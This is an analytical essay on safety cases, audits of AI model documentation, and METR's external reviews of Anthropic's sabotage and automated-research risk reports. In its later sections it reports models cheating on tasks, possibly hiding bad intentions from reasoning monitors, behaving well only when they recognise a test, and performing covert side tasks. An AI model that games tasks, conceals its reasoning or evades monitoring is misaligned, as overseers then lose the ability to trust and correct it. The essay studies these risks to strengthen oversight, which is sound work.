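The Nimrod case supports Leveson's diagnosis of confirmation bias better than it supports her remedy. The assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" is a clear example of that bias. But BAE's engineers did list the fire hazard, as H73, and the failures came in the steps that should have followed. A team that rates a known fire hazard as tolerable could presumably do the same with a hazard found by a better method.

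Most defenders of safety cases accept the criticisms and blame poor practice. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used. He wanted the ministry to keep them but rename them "Risk Cases", as a reminder that they are about managing risk and do not assume safety. Hawkins, of the University of York, a centre of research on safety cases, concedes that confirmation bias and paperwork cases are real problems. He argues that engineers need a better process for writing cases, and that new notations and software will not help much.

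The proposed process makes the author look for objections at every level of the argument. Hawkins illustrates it with an insulin pump. The author first claims that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and defines "adequately safe" and "routine use". The author then divides this claim into smaller ones: that the pump's makers have dealt adequately with the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Before dividing these further, the author must ask what might be wrong with the argument, such as an incomplete list of hazards, and answer each challenge by adding evidence or changing the argument. The case then goes to an independent reviewer, and the author has to revise it whenever the pump or its use changes. Hawkins also separates the reasons for thinking the pump safe from the reasons for trusting the evidence, such as the competence of the testers, because a case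 that mixes the two becomes long and hard to follow.

This would probably help a merely careless author, but one who badly wants the pump on the market still chooses which challenges to raise, and may choose easy ones. The simplified example shows how the process is meant to work, but not how much it reduces bias.

The defenders' better argument is that a written safety case gives the regulator something specific to attack. Every regulator who approves a system relies on some argument that the evidence is good enough, whether or not anybody has written it down. *Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011), a set of lecture slides by another York researcher, lists implicit arguments among the obstacles to judging safety, along with the fact that developers know more about their products than regulators do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, also describe the safety case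 as a way to open the argument to wider challenge. They were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and their later version, Assurance 2.0, requires authors to deal with defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be wrong.

But a written argument is only useful if a competent person reads it looking for faults. The word "Open" beside H73 was easy to challenge, but QinetiQ's representatives did not read that far. In an earlier article that Haddon-Cave quotes, Kelly had warned that organisations often have people who can build a safety case but lack people who can challenge one. Kelly also warned of the "apologetic" safety case, in which the author admits that something does not quite work and then explains why this is acceptable.

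Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aviation gives some support to both Leveson and the defenders. They divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. In an early step, engineers check that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards, and in one of the last, they verify that the finished system meets those requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify. They attribute all the failures behind such accidents to the earlier step. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, engineers had not dealt with what would happen if a single sensor gave a false reading. Leveson is therefore right that the search for hazards deserves most of the effort. However, a written case also has to state which hazards its authors considered, so an alert reader may notice one that is missing.

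### How the dispute moved to AI

Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for AI in 2024, partly because aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries already used them. Clymer and colleagues gave the same reason in a paper that year, and researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have since drafted sample cases that build on their work. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have adopted the name but little of the method. They argue that if none of the older industries' techniques carry over, those industries' use of safety cases is no reason for AI developers to use them.

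Their main complaint is that AI safety cases are written too late. Engineers in older industries start a safety case when they start the design, and maintain it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because its developer has tested it and found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that testing is only one step. AI developers would similarly have to consider, before training, whether to limit what a model can learn about weapons, or whether a new design would make its reasoning harder to inspect. A case written after such decisions cannot influence them, and Feakins and colleagues warn that it may become what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety".

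They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One sample case includes test results as direct support for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but leaves out the reasoning that would show why good results mean low risk.

Some of their other objections are weaker. Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators should read a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's defence ministry has considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were designed to replace safety cases. But both points concern Haddon-Cave's proposal, which was essentially a renamed safety case. Clymer and colleagues proposed a separate document arguing against the developer, which is much closer to the opposed advocates whom Dewatripont and Tirole studied. The ministry's decision therefore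 provides very little evidence about whether their proposal would work.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases on grounds similar to Leveson's, arguing that they have bad effects on how people think and that developers would do better to focus on gathering evidence. (Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic draws a related contrast between a safety case and a risk report.) Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does gather evidence about risk throughout development. This accurately describes good practice in other industries, but Greenblatt's worry applies to the cases AI companies are likely to write.

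*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Ibrahim Habli (who also co-wrote the 2026 paper) and colleagues at York, describes what a fuller case might contain. BIG stands for "balanced", "integrated" and "grounded". A balanced case weighs safety against other concerns such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects those social and ethical questions to the technical evidence, so that a reader can trace one to the other. A grounded case follows established engineering practice, such as judging a system in the setting where it will be used and putting the most effort into the largest risks. The scheme covers simple AI components as well as the most advanced models. This breadth might have worried Haddon-Cave, who wanted succinct safety cases and had seen serious hazards get lost among trivial ones.

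Judging a system in its setting is particularly hard for a general-purpose model. Bloomfield and Rushby note that American regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers but do not certify software separately, because its safety depends on what it controls. The developer of a large AI model cannot know all the products that other companies will build with it, and so cannot list all the hazards. No one understands learned models well enough to show that they will behave as specified in every circumstance. Traditional engineers would add a separate, simpler safeguard to monitor a component they could not trust. The company and national AI safety frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined in 2024 relied instead on adjusting the model itself, which the two compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They found no mention of separate safeguards in these frameworks.

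### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Nobody has good evidence on how much safety cases reduce accidents, in AI or any other field. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged this when they recommended safety cases. The York review *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* left open which research methods could produce such evidence and how to judge it.

Disasters are so rare that it is hard to tell whether safety cases prevent them. Suppose an industry has one catastrophic accident every ten years on average, and that safety cases cut the rate in half. The chance of a decade without an accident would rise from 37% to 61%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence that they work. A conventional statistical test would need about 200 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Researchers could shorten the wait by pooling data from several industries, but those industries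 differ in many other ways.

Comparing accident rates before and after a country adopts safety cases is also misleading. Governments have tended to demand them after a disaster, such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, so the years before adoption are likely to be unusually bad, and the record would probably improve afterwards even if the new rules did nothing. Governments also tend to bring in other reforms at the same time. The Nimrod inquiry has changed official guidance. *Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, wrote for its inspectors, has an appendix on the shortcomings and traps that the accident exposed. This shows that regulators took the lesson seriously, but not that there have been fewer accidents as a result.

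Accident inquiries cannot fill this gap, because they only examine the documents behind disasters. They are the best source on how a safety document goes wrong, since investigators can follow a single hazard from the engineer who left it open to the official who called it tolerable. But Haddon-Cave spent two years on the Nimrod because one had exploded, and nobody has made a comparable study of the safety cases of aircraft that flew until they retired. If nine in ten safety cases were as poor as the Nimrod's and this had no effect on accidents, investigators would still find a poor one behind nine disasters in ten. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have saved XV230. He may well be right, since the hazard was on the list and engineers could have dealt with it, but this is a judgement about one aircraft, made with hindsight. To learn how often such documents are inadequate,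 somebody has to examine a sample chosen without regard to what happened afterwards.

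## What audits of model cards and system cards have found

Documentation audits come closer to providing such a sample. Auditors collect published documents, regardless of what happened to the models afterwards, and check each against a list of things a developer should disclose. Several research groups have done this for AI since 2023. They agree that developers publish scores much more readily than the details a reader needs to interpret them, but they disagree sharply about which developers are most open.

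### Test scores without their settings

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit, assembled 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed questions and scoring rules. The results come from leaderboards and company blogs as well as model cards. The audit's software checks whether each result comes with the settings an outsider would need to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, it requires only the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, where a model carries out a task in many steps, it also requires the software the model ran in, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

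Reuel and colleagues sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. At least one required setting was missing from 96.5% of them, and the plan and limits were missing from every agent test. A model that reaches its length limit before finishing its answer may fail a test it could have passed, so a reader who doesn't know the limit cannot tell whether a low score on a dangerous task reflects low ability or weak elicitation.

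The advocacy incentive probably explains little of that 96.5%. In November 2026 the live version of the EvalEval Coalition's tool, *Evaluation Cards*, attributed 92% of its results to third parties rather than the models' developers. Carelessness and the lack of a common format are likelier causes, and some settings may have been lost when the tool imported the results. A better test of the incentive is the 180 cases where a developer and an outsider both reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. On average the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none. Developers trying to promote their models might well leave out settings, but so might honest developers who typed scores into blog posts while outsiders used testing software that recorded the settings automatically.

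Readers can rarely check one party's score against another's, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where different organisations had used the same scoring rule, their scores diverged by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. This figure may overstate the disagreement, because the tool applies the same threshold to every test and does not account for chance variation. Among all pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% diverged.

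Safety benchmarks did comparatively well, as developers were the only source for 0.8% of their results, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. However, these figures leave out the many private tests that developers use to judge safety.

By November, the live tool had grown to 134,652 combinations, and the share with a missing setting had fallen to 78%. Reporting may have improved, but a change in the mix of sources could also explain the drop.

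### Safety sections in model cards

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, on how fully they covered 11 topics. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its computing requirements and the measures used to test it. About 65% covered safety evaluation, 60% covered bias and 20% covered interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. According to a caption in the paper, coverage of safety-critical topics is "often" below 50%, but of the figures in the text, only the one for interpretability is that low. The larger problem was that many cards mentioned safety tests or limitations without giving any detail. The information was also hard to find because the cards used 947 different section titles, including 97 for information about how to use the model.

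In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on the same site. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had safety-specific content. The researchers measured coverage by searching for keywords, so a stock warning could count, and they complained that many safety sections contained little else. They also found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of these keywords in its card. If users punished silence about safety, as the economic theory of disclosure requires, one would expect some relationship. But all 500 models were popular, so the comparison could miss models that users had avoided.

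Mamirov and colleagues went on to score 50 models on a 100-point scale, with 45 of the points for safety tests and critical risks. Three language models read what a web search had found about each model and voted on whether each item was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The whole exercise cost less than $3. Documentation of deceptive behaviour, worth up to 4 points per model, was the weakest area. The 50 models lost 148 of the 200 points available for it, and 116 of the 200 available for child safety. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) found a similar gap among 14 popular image and video generators. Only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models had sections dedicated to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and several widely used generators, including Midjourney, had no public card.

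The best-known audit, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which range from the sources of training data to the effects of a model after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages are not directly comparable because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and some of the others had become stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for a description of its model's capabilities as vague as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

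Fourteen companies submitted reports on themselves in 2024, but only seven did in 2025, and the researchers compiled the other six reports from public sources. Mistral, which stopped submitting, lost 37 points, but Meta lost 29 despite submitting in both years. After the researchers sent out provisional scores, the companies' corrections and additions raised the average by almost ten points, so the index partly measures how much effort companies put into responding to it.

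Some of the decline was real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on, which readers need to know because a model may have memorised the answers.

The two audits came out in the same month but ranked xAI, the developer of Grok, very differently. The Index put it joint last with 14 points out of 100, while Mamirov and colleagues put it among the leaders with about 80%. Timing may explain some of the difference, because the Index assessed Grok 3 and xAI published a card for Grok 4.1 that November. But the choice of checklist probably matters more. The Index has 34 indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, and xAI satisfied at most three of them. Readers can therefore learn little from a transparency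 score without knowing what the checklist covered.

### Reports on chemical and biological tests

A narrower checklist can cover the details that a particular verdict depends on. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote one for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, AI companies and civil society.

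STREAM has 28 items. The developer should first explain which danger the test is about and which results would rule it in or out, and give a sample question. It should then state how many questions there were, how it marked the answers, which version of the model it tested, whether safeguards were switched on, and how it elicited the model's capabilities. Scores should come with a measure of uncertainty and a comparison, preferably with human experts. The developer should also connect the results to its conclusion, say what evidence would have changed that conclusion, and report any notable disagreement about how to interpret the results and how much time there was to interpret them before release. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer may show it to an independent body instead and publish that body's confirmation.

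*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from that spring: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available. For most tests, two of the researchers marked the report independently, and they invited the companies to object before settling the results. Some of STREAM's items are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable items on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Seven items were not satisfied by any company on any test, including a sample question, a full account of elicitation and a concrete statement of what would have falsified the conclusion.

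Reed and colleagues also showed how an omission can change what a reader takes from a score. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model turned out to have beaten the experts on three of the six tests and to be plausibly level with them on the rest. (On one test, the experts had sat a harder version.)

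OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, where the models had to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder version that required all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. A reader of OpenAI's report would have missed real progress in a worrying skill. Still, this is poor evidence of bias, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after the report had come out. OpenAI had also made a different biology test harder than the original and clearly said so.

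Three reports from one spring cannot represent the industry, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time. They called for more comparisons of the same kind. These could draw on Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which lists 28 cards that nine developers published between April 2025 and September 2026.

### Who the assessors were

Readers need to know both how a test worked and whether the person who ran it had a reason to want a particular result. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore designed a checklist that covers the assessors' expertise and background, their access to the model, the time and computing power they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. It also covers the purpose and method of the evaluation, and whether the assessors explained their choices, assumptions and limitations.

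Staufer and colleagues graded 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine components, each scored 0, 1 or 2. The reports averaged 1.30 for limitations and 1.25 for describing what the assessors had evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection, payment and conflicts of interest. Just three reports included anything on integrity, mostly about the people hired to take the tests for comparison with the model. Twelve gave some account of the assessors' expertise, but only three described their background. None specified when its findings would go out of date.

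Reports by outside assessors, including METR and the British government's AI safety institute, showed the same pattern. All seven scored zero for integrity. An expert who writes such reports told the researchers that authors leave these details out because they lack time or think the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work. The omission arguably does more harm in an outsider's report, since readers value that report mainly for its independence.

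### Reading the argument

An audit can also check whether a document's evidence supports its conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman did this in June 2025 for the dangerous-capability tests of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He found that the companies reported results that often looked strong, then concluded that their models were safe enough without explaining why.

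Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help with biological weapons. It concluded that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released with it, was below the threshold for those safeguards. Anthropic published Sonnet 4's test scores and gave thresholds for many of the tests, but mostly did not say what those thresholds meant or which tests it had based its conclusion on. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but as Stein-Perlman observed, a model less capable than a dangerous one can still be dangerous. In an earlier report, Anthropic had called one of its biology tests saturated, meaning that models did too well on it for the test to rule out danger. It used the test again in the Claude 4 report without repeating the warning.

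In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic partly fixed this by explaining why its experts' ratings of Mythos 5.1 pointed to a model below the biological threshold, and why it was dropping a test it no longer trusted. But the card's "inconclusive" result on political influence is open to much the same complaint Stein-Perlman made in 2025, because it is unclear what score would have counted as a bad result. The comparison is also imperfect because the biological threshold in the 2026 card is higher than the one at issue for Sonnet 4.

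Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimate their models because of poor elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts. Meta reported weak results on some hacking tests, and when other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman believes Meta was right that its model had no dangerous hacking abilities, but that its tests could not support this conclusion. Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked, because outsiders see too little of the companies' elicitation to study it systematically. The examples show that large errors happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

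Close reading and counting lead to the same complaint about what would change a company's mind, but they differ on Anthropic's thresholds. Reed and colleagues gave Anthropic credit for publishing a threshold for each test and asked only that it explain how the results combined. Stein-Perlman examined the thresholds themselves and called at least two of them absurd. That is one reader's judgement, and another expert might defend them, but an auditor who only checks that a threshold exists never considers whether it makes sense.

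### What a high score leaves open

Checklists measure whether information is disclosed, but that information may be false or irrelevant. A developer could publish every setting, name its assessors and give a margin of error for a test it chose because the model was sure to do well, and it would deserve a high disclosure score. It could then use that score for safetywashing, which means presenting work or disclosures as safety progress when they do little for safety. The temptation to do this grows as more customers and regulators look at the scores.

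The scoring rules themselves can favour such a developer. In the scheme that Mamirov and colleagues use, a description of tests for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, is worth 4 points out of 100, as much as the entire section on what the developer does to reduce risk. In *Audit Cards*, a report can earn full marks for review by openly stating that no review took place and justifying its absence. This is reasonable as a measure of candour, but the total gives that report the same credit for review as one that was thoroughly reviewed.

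A low score can also mislead. Missing documentation does not mean missing safeguards, according to the audit of image and video generators. Comparisons like the one by Reed and colleagues also let the most secretive companies escape criticism, because their reports contain too little to compare. The Transparency Index avoids this by scoring some companies that refuse to take part.

McCaslin and colleagues state that their checklist, STREAM, covers the quality of reporting and not the quality of the tests or of the conclusions drawn from them. They intend it partly to give outside experts enough detail to judge the tests and conclusions for themselves. Reuel and colleagues similarly describe their measure of completeness as one of "adequacy not rigor", and award no grades or rankings, which leaves developers with less to game.

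Mamirov and colleagues rank providers and accept that a company might write to raise its score. They reply that superficial statements earn less than detailed ones, that a majority of three language models must agree, and that selective disclosure will show up when readers compare a company's documents with its peers' or with its own earlier ones. The last point is the most persuasive, since a test that disappears between one card and the next is easy to notice. The others help less, because a company can write in detail and still leave things out, and three models reading the same search results will probably miss the same omission.

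Staufer and colleagues answer that other fields also deal with false disclosures, through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action, and that explicit disclosure is a first step toward both. If a company states in writing that its assessors had no financial interest in the result, a court or a journalist has something definite to disprove. This is a good answer when the author is lying, but a sincere author who stopped testing too early can complete the whole checklist truthfully.

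## Outside review of a written safety argument

An outside reviewer who can question the developer and see its private evidence may find problems that no checklist would reveal. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk documents this way several times since 2025, asking about the evidence behind each one and publishing its own assessment. These reviews show in unusual detail how well a developer's argument withstands a competent reader's search for faults.

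### How METR conducts a review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first such review. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might corrupt its successors' training data. In August 2025 a small METR team received Anthropic's full report, the redacted version the company planned to publish, a draft critique by Anthropic's own staff, and sample data from earlier tests. The team could also question employees in a shared chat channel.

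METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. Several concerned the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic reads this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but a model penalised in training for writing down such thoughts may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

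The first answer could be wrong without anyone at Anthropic having lied, and someone who had only the published report could not have asked the question. METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with the beliefs of employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one volunteer, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

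METR assesses each main claim in a document in three ways. It rates "adequacy of information", which is whether the company explained its evidence clearly and included whatever it could easily have added, and "analytical rigor", which is whether the reasoning supports the claim. Separately, it states whether it agrees with the claim, using evidence from any source. METR also lists its individual objections and grades each as minor, significant or critical. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but does not overturn the document's main conclusion, while a critical issue leads METR to disagree with that conclusion. In the three reviews discussed here, METR found no critical issues.

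Finally, METR compares the redacted text with the original. It considers how much the company removed, whether the stated reasons are accurate, whether those reasons justify what the public loses, and whether the missing passages matter to METR's own disagreements. In March 2026 it examined five redactions in a later report. Anthropic had attributed four of them to intellectual property, but METR noted that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. METR thought all five redactions were reasonable, but that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little harm.

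### How the reviews changed

METR's October 2025 review covers only the final text of Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, there were three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new. The report presumably improved, but readers of the review learn little about what Anthropic originally got wrong. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might hide bad intentions out of something like instinct, without writing any reasoning that Anthropic could catch.

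METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked more than two dozen questions and again agreed with the company's conclusion, this time that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it doubted that Anthropic's tests for bad behaviour would have caught everything, because the model might recognise a test and behave well during it. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, METR also found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for its predecessor, although it had not checked the two models in quite the same way. Its other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

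Anthropic answered some of METR's objections in private. For instance, it had dismissed one test result as unreliable because the model had plainly not shown its full ability, but it had not published the score. When Anthropic confirmed that the score was low, METR withdrew its objection and marked it as resolved by private correspondence. METR was also concerned that Opus 4.6 had scored worryingly well on a test of carrying out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic replied that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors.

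This time METR published two reviews, one of the text it received in February and one of a revised text from March. It listed every objection that no longer applied after the revision: two significant issues, six minor ones and one that Anthropic had already partly answered in private. Readers could therefore see what Anthropic had changed in response to METR's questions.

### A survey of sixteen employees

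In February 2026 Anthropic also published its first general risk report. One section covered the danger that AI systems might take over scientific research and speed up progress in weapons or in AI itself beyond anyone's control. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, is the most critical of the three.

Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate AI research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low. Ordinary tests could no longer support the claim about entry-level researchers because the model did too well on most of them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

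The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven employees chose the lowest available answer, "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. As METR had pointed out in March, three others said that a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five again and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then wrote in the risk report that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

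During the review, METR learned that one of the five people had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that the published statement was inaccurate and that Anthropic should have reported fifteen answers below 50% and one missing answer. METR graded this as a significant issue.

The miscount changed one answer in sixteen, but the answer options weakened all of them. An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 1% would both have ticked "unlikely". Even a unanimous result would therefore have been compatible with nearly even odds that the model could soon replace a researcher, which is hard to reconcile with a "very low" risk. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

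METR regarded the size of the sample as a minor issue. The arithmetic suggests that it deserves some weight. Suppose that one employee in ten believed the model met the threshold. The chance that a random sample of 16 would include none of them is

0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19

or almost one in five. A larger survey would be much less likely to miss a minority of that size, and the minority might include the people who had pushed the model hardest. METR asked Anthropic to describe in future how long participants had used the model and with what kind of access.

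The survey's wording could also have led employees to understate the model's abilities. Its title referred to ASL-4, Anthropic's name at the time for a stricter level of safety requirements, and employees read in the opening lines that their answers were a main input in deciding whether the model had reached that level. The key question appeared in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not consider it inappropriate to mention the survey's purpose, but thought the title, the opening and the table might all nudge people to rate the model as less capable. As employees, the respondents could also work out what an inconvenient answer would mean for their employer.

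METR objected that Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied higher risk, and that they might have felt more pressure in a conversation than in a questionnaire. METR found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it saw, but it did not see the conversations themselves. Selective follow-up can distort a survey even without pressure. Suppose four people misunderstood the question, so that two overrated the model and two underrated it. A company that goes back only to those with worrying answers will correct the two overestimates and leave the two underestimates, so the final count will be too low even if each conversation is fair. While it is natural to check a surprising answer, checking only the unwelcome ones is typical of motivated reasoning.

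A better survey might not have solved the problem. Running randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made METR sceptical that people can accurately judge what AI does for their work. It especially doubted that they could judge how much a model they barely knew could achieve with the best possible tools.

The rest of the argument also had gaps. Ruling out full automation does not rule out a model that could speed up AI research dramatically without replacing researchers, for example by doing all the engineering and running and analysing all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR also thought it likely that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but said that Anthropic should have argued for this explicitly, ideally with evidence comparing the fields.

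### Agreement with the conclusion but not the argument

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. In its summary of the original review, it said it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's report alone. Two pieces of outside evidence persuaded it: its own tests of Opus 4.6, and months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic also supplied useful private evidence, such as examples of the model's mistakes, but METR did not think this was enough either.

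Much of the outside evidence became available only after Anthropic had released the model. A company deciding whether to release a model does not yet have months of safe public use as evidence, and if the model is dangerous, the public finds out by being harmed. METR's agreement in May therefore does little to show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for its conclusion in February.

Months without bad news are also better evidence against some dangers than others. A company that had used Opus 4.6 to automate a whole field of research would have had commercial reasons to announce it, so the lack of such an announcement is fairly reassuring. The lack of reports is weaker evidence against covert sabotage, because nobody would notice sabotage that succeeded. METR's March verdict on sabotage also took into account a few weeks of public use without incidents, which should count for less there.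 NASA's managers similarly drew too much comfort from 24 safe shuttle flights.

METR agreed with the main conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate, and its grading system partly hides this difference. An issue is critical only if it makes METR disagree with the main conclusion, so no flaw in the survey could count as critical once METR had outside reasons to accept that conclusion. METR acknowledged that without the outside evidence, it would probably have graded some issues as critical unless Anthropic had given it much more evidence. A hurried reader could see "Agree" beside the main claim and no critical issues, and miss METR's criticism of the argument.

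As in March, METR published two versions of the May review. The original assessed the report as Anthropic had published it. The updated version assessed the text METR expected after Anthropic had acknowledged the missing answer and added "modest" to its description of the improvements in the survey question. The original found a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence, and the updated version found none. If METR had published only the updated version, readers would have thought that Anthropic had summarised its survey accurately all along. METR advised people to read the original.

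Publishing both reviews also gives companies a reason not to overstate their case in the first place, because the criticism of the first version stays on the record. If a correction erased that criticism, a company could overstate its case, wait to see what the reviewer caught, and fix only that.

### How independent METR is

None of the three reviews mentions whether Anthropic paid METR. Staufer and colleagues found the same omission in every outside assessment they examined, and experiments on auditors' pay, covered later, show why readers might want to know. Even an unpaid reviewer may depend on a developer for access. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists both its reviews of company risk assessments and a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both kinds of work require companies' cooperation, so a reviewer known for harshness might receive fewer invitations.

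According to Mowshowitz, a METR employee also helped test the system Anthropic uses to monitor its models' behaviour inside the company, and found several new weaknesses. Such work makes METR a better-informed critic, but it also gives METR a working relationship it could lose.

Anthropic controlled most of what METR saw. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of the effective computing power used to train Opus 4, and it did not check whether Anthropic should have published the private evidence behind the survey. METR wrote that it had to assume good faith on many points in the October review, and that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them. In the episode with the assumptions list, for example, METR's question uncovered a mistake because Anthropic investigated and honestly reported what it found. This kind of review can therefore do a good deal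 to guard against motivated reasoning, but much less to guard against deception.

The two organisations have a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reads each review before publication. This led to no changes in October or May. In March METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6, and said the missing information did not matter to its main conclusions. But for both 2026 reviews Anthropic could also veto publication. METR said this was because the reviews were a pilot, and that it aimed to limit the company to redactions in future.

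Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which made the veto less useful to the company. In the disclosure games described earlier, an author can hide bad news when readers do not know whether the evidence exists. Here, anyone who had heard about the review could have suspected that Anthropic had blocked it if it never appeared. A veto can still influence a reviewer even if it is never used, because a reviewer who wants to publish has a reason to soften the draft. METR's blunt criticism of the survey suggests that it did not soften much. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in each of these reviews, so we don't know whether the company would have let it publish a review that rejected one.

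### When Anthropic must commission a review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes external review as an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures for it exist. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic must arrange a review whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. It must also complete a full review if a risk report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

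A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. It crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic did not think the models in METR's three reviews were near the threshold, so these rules would not have required any of those reviews unless the Trust had asked for one.

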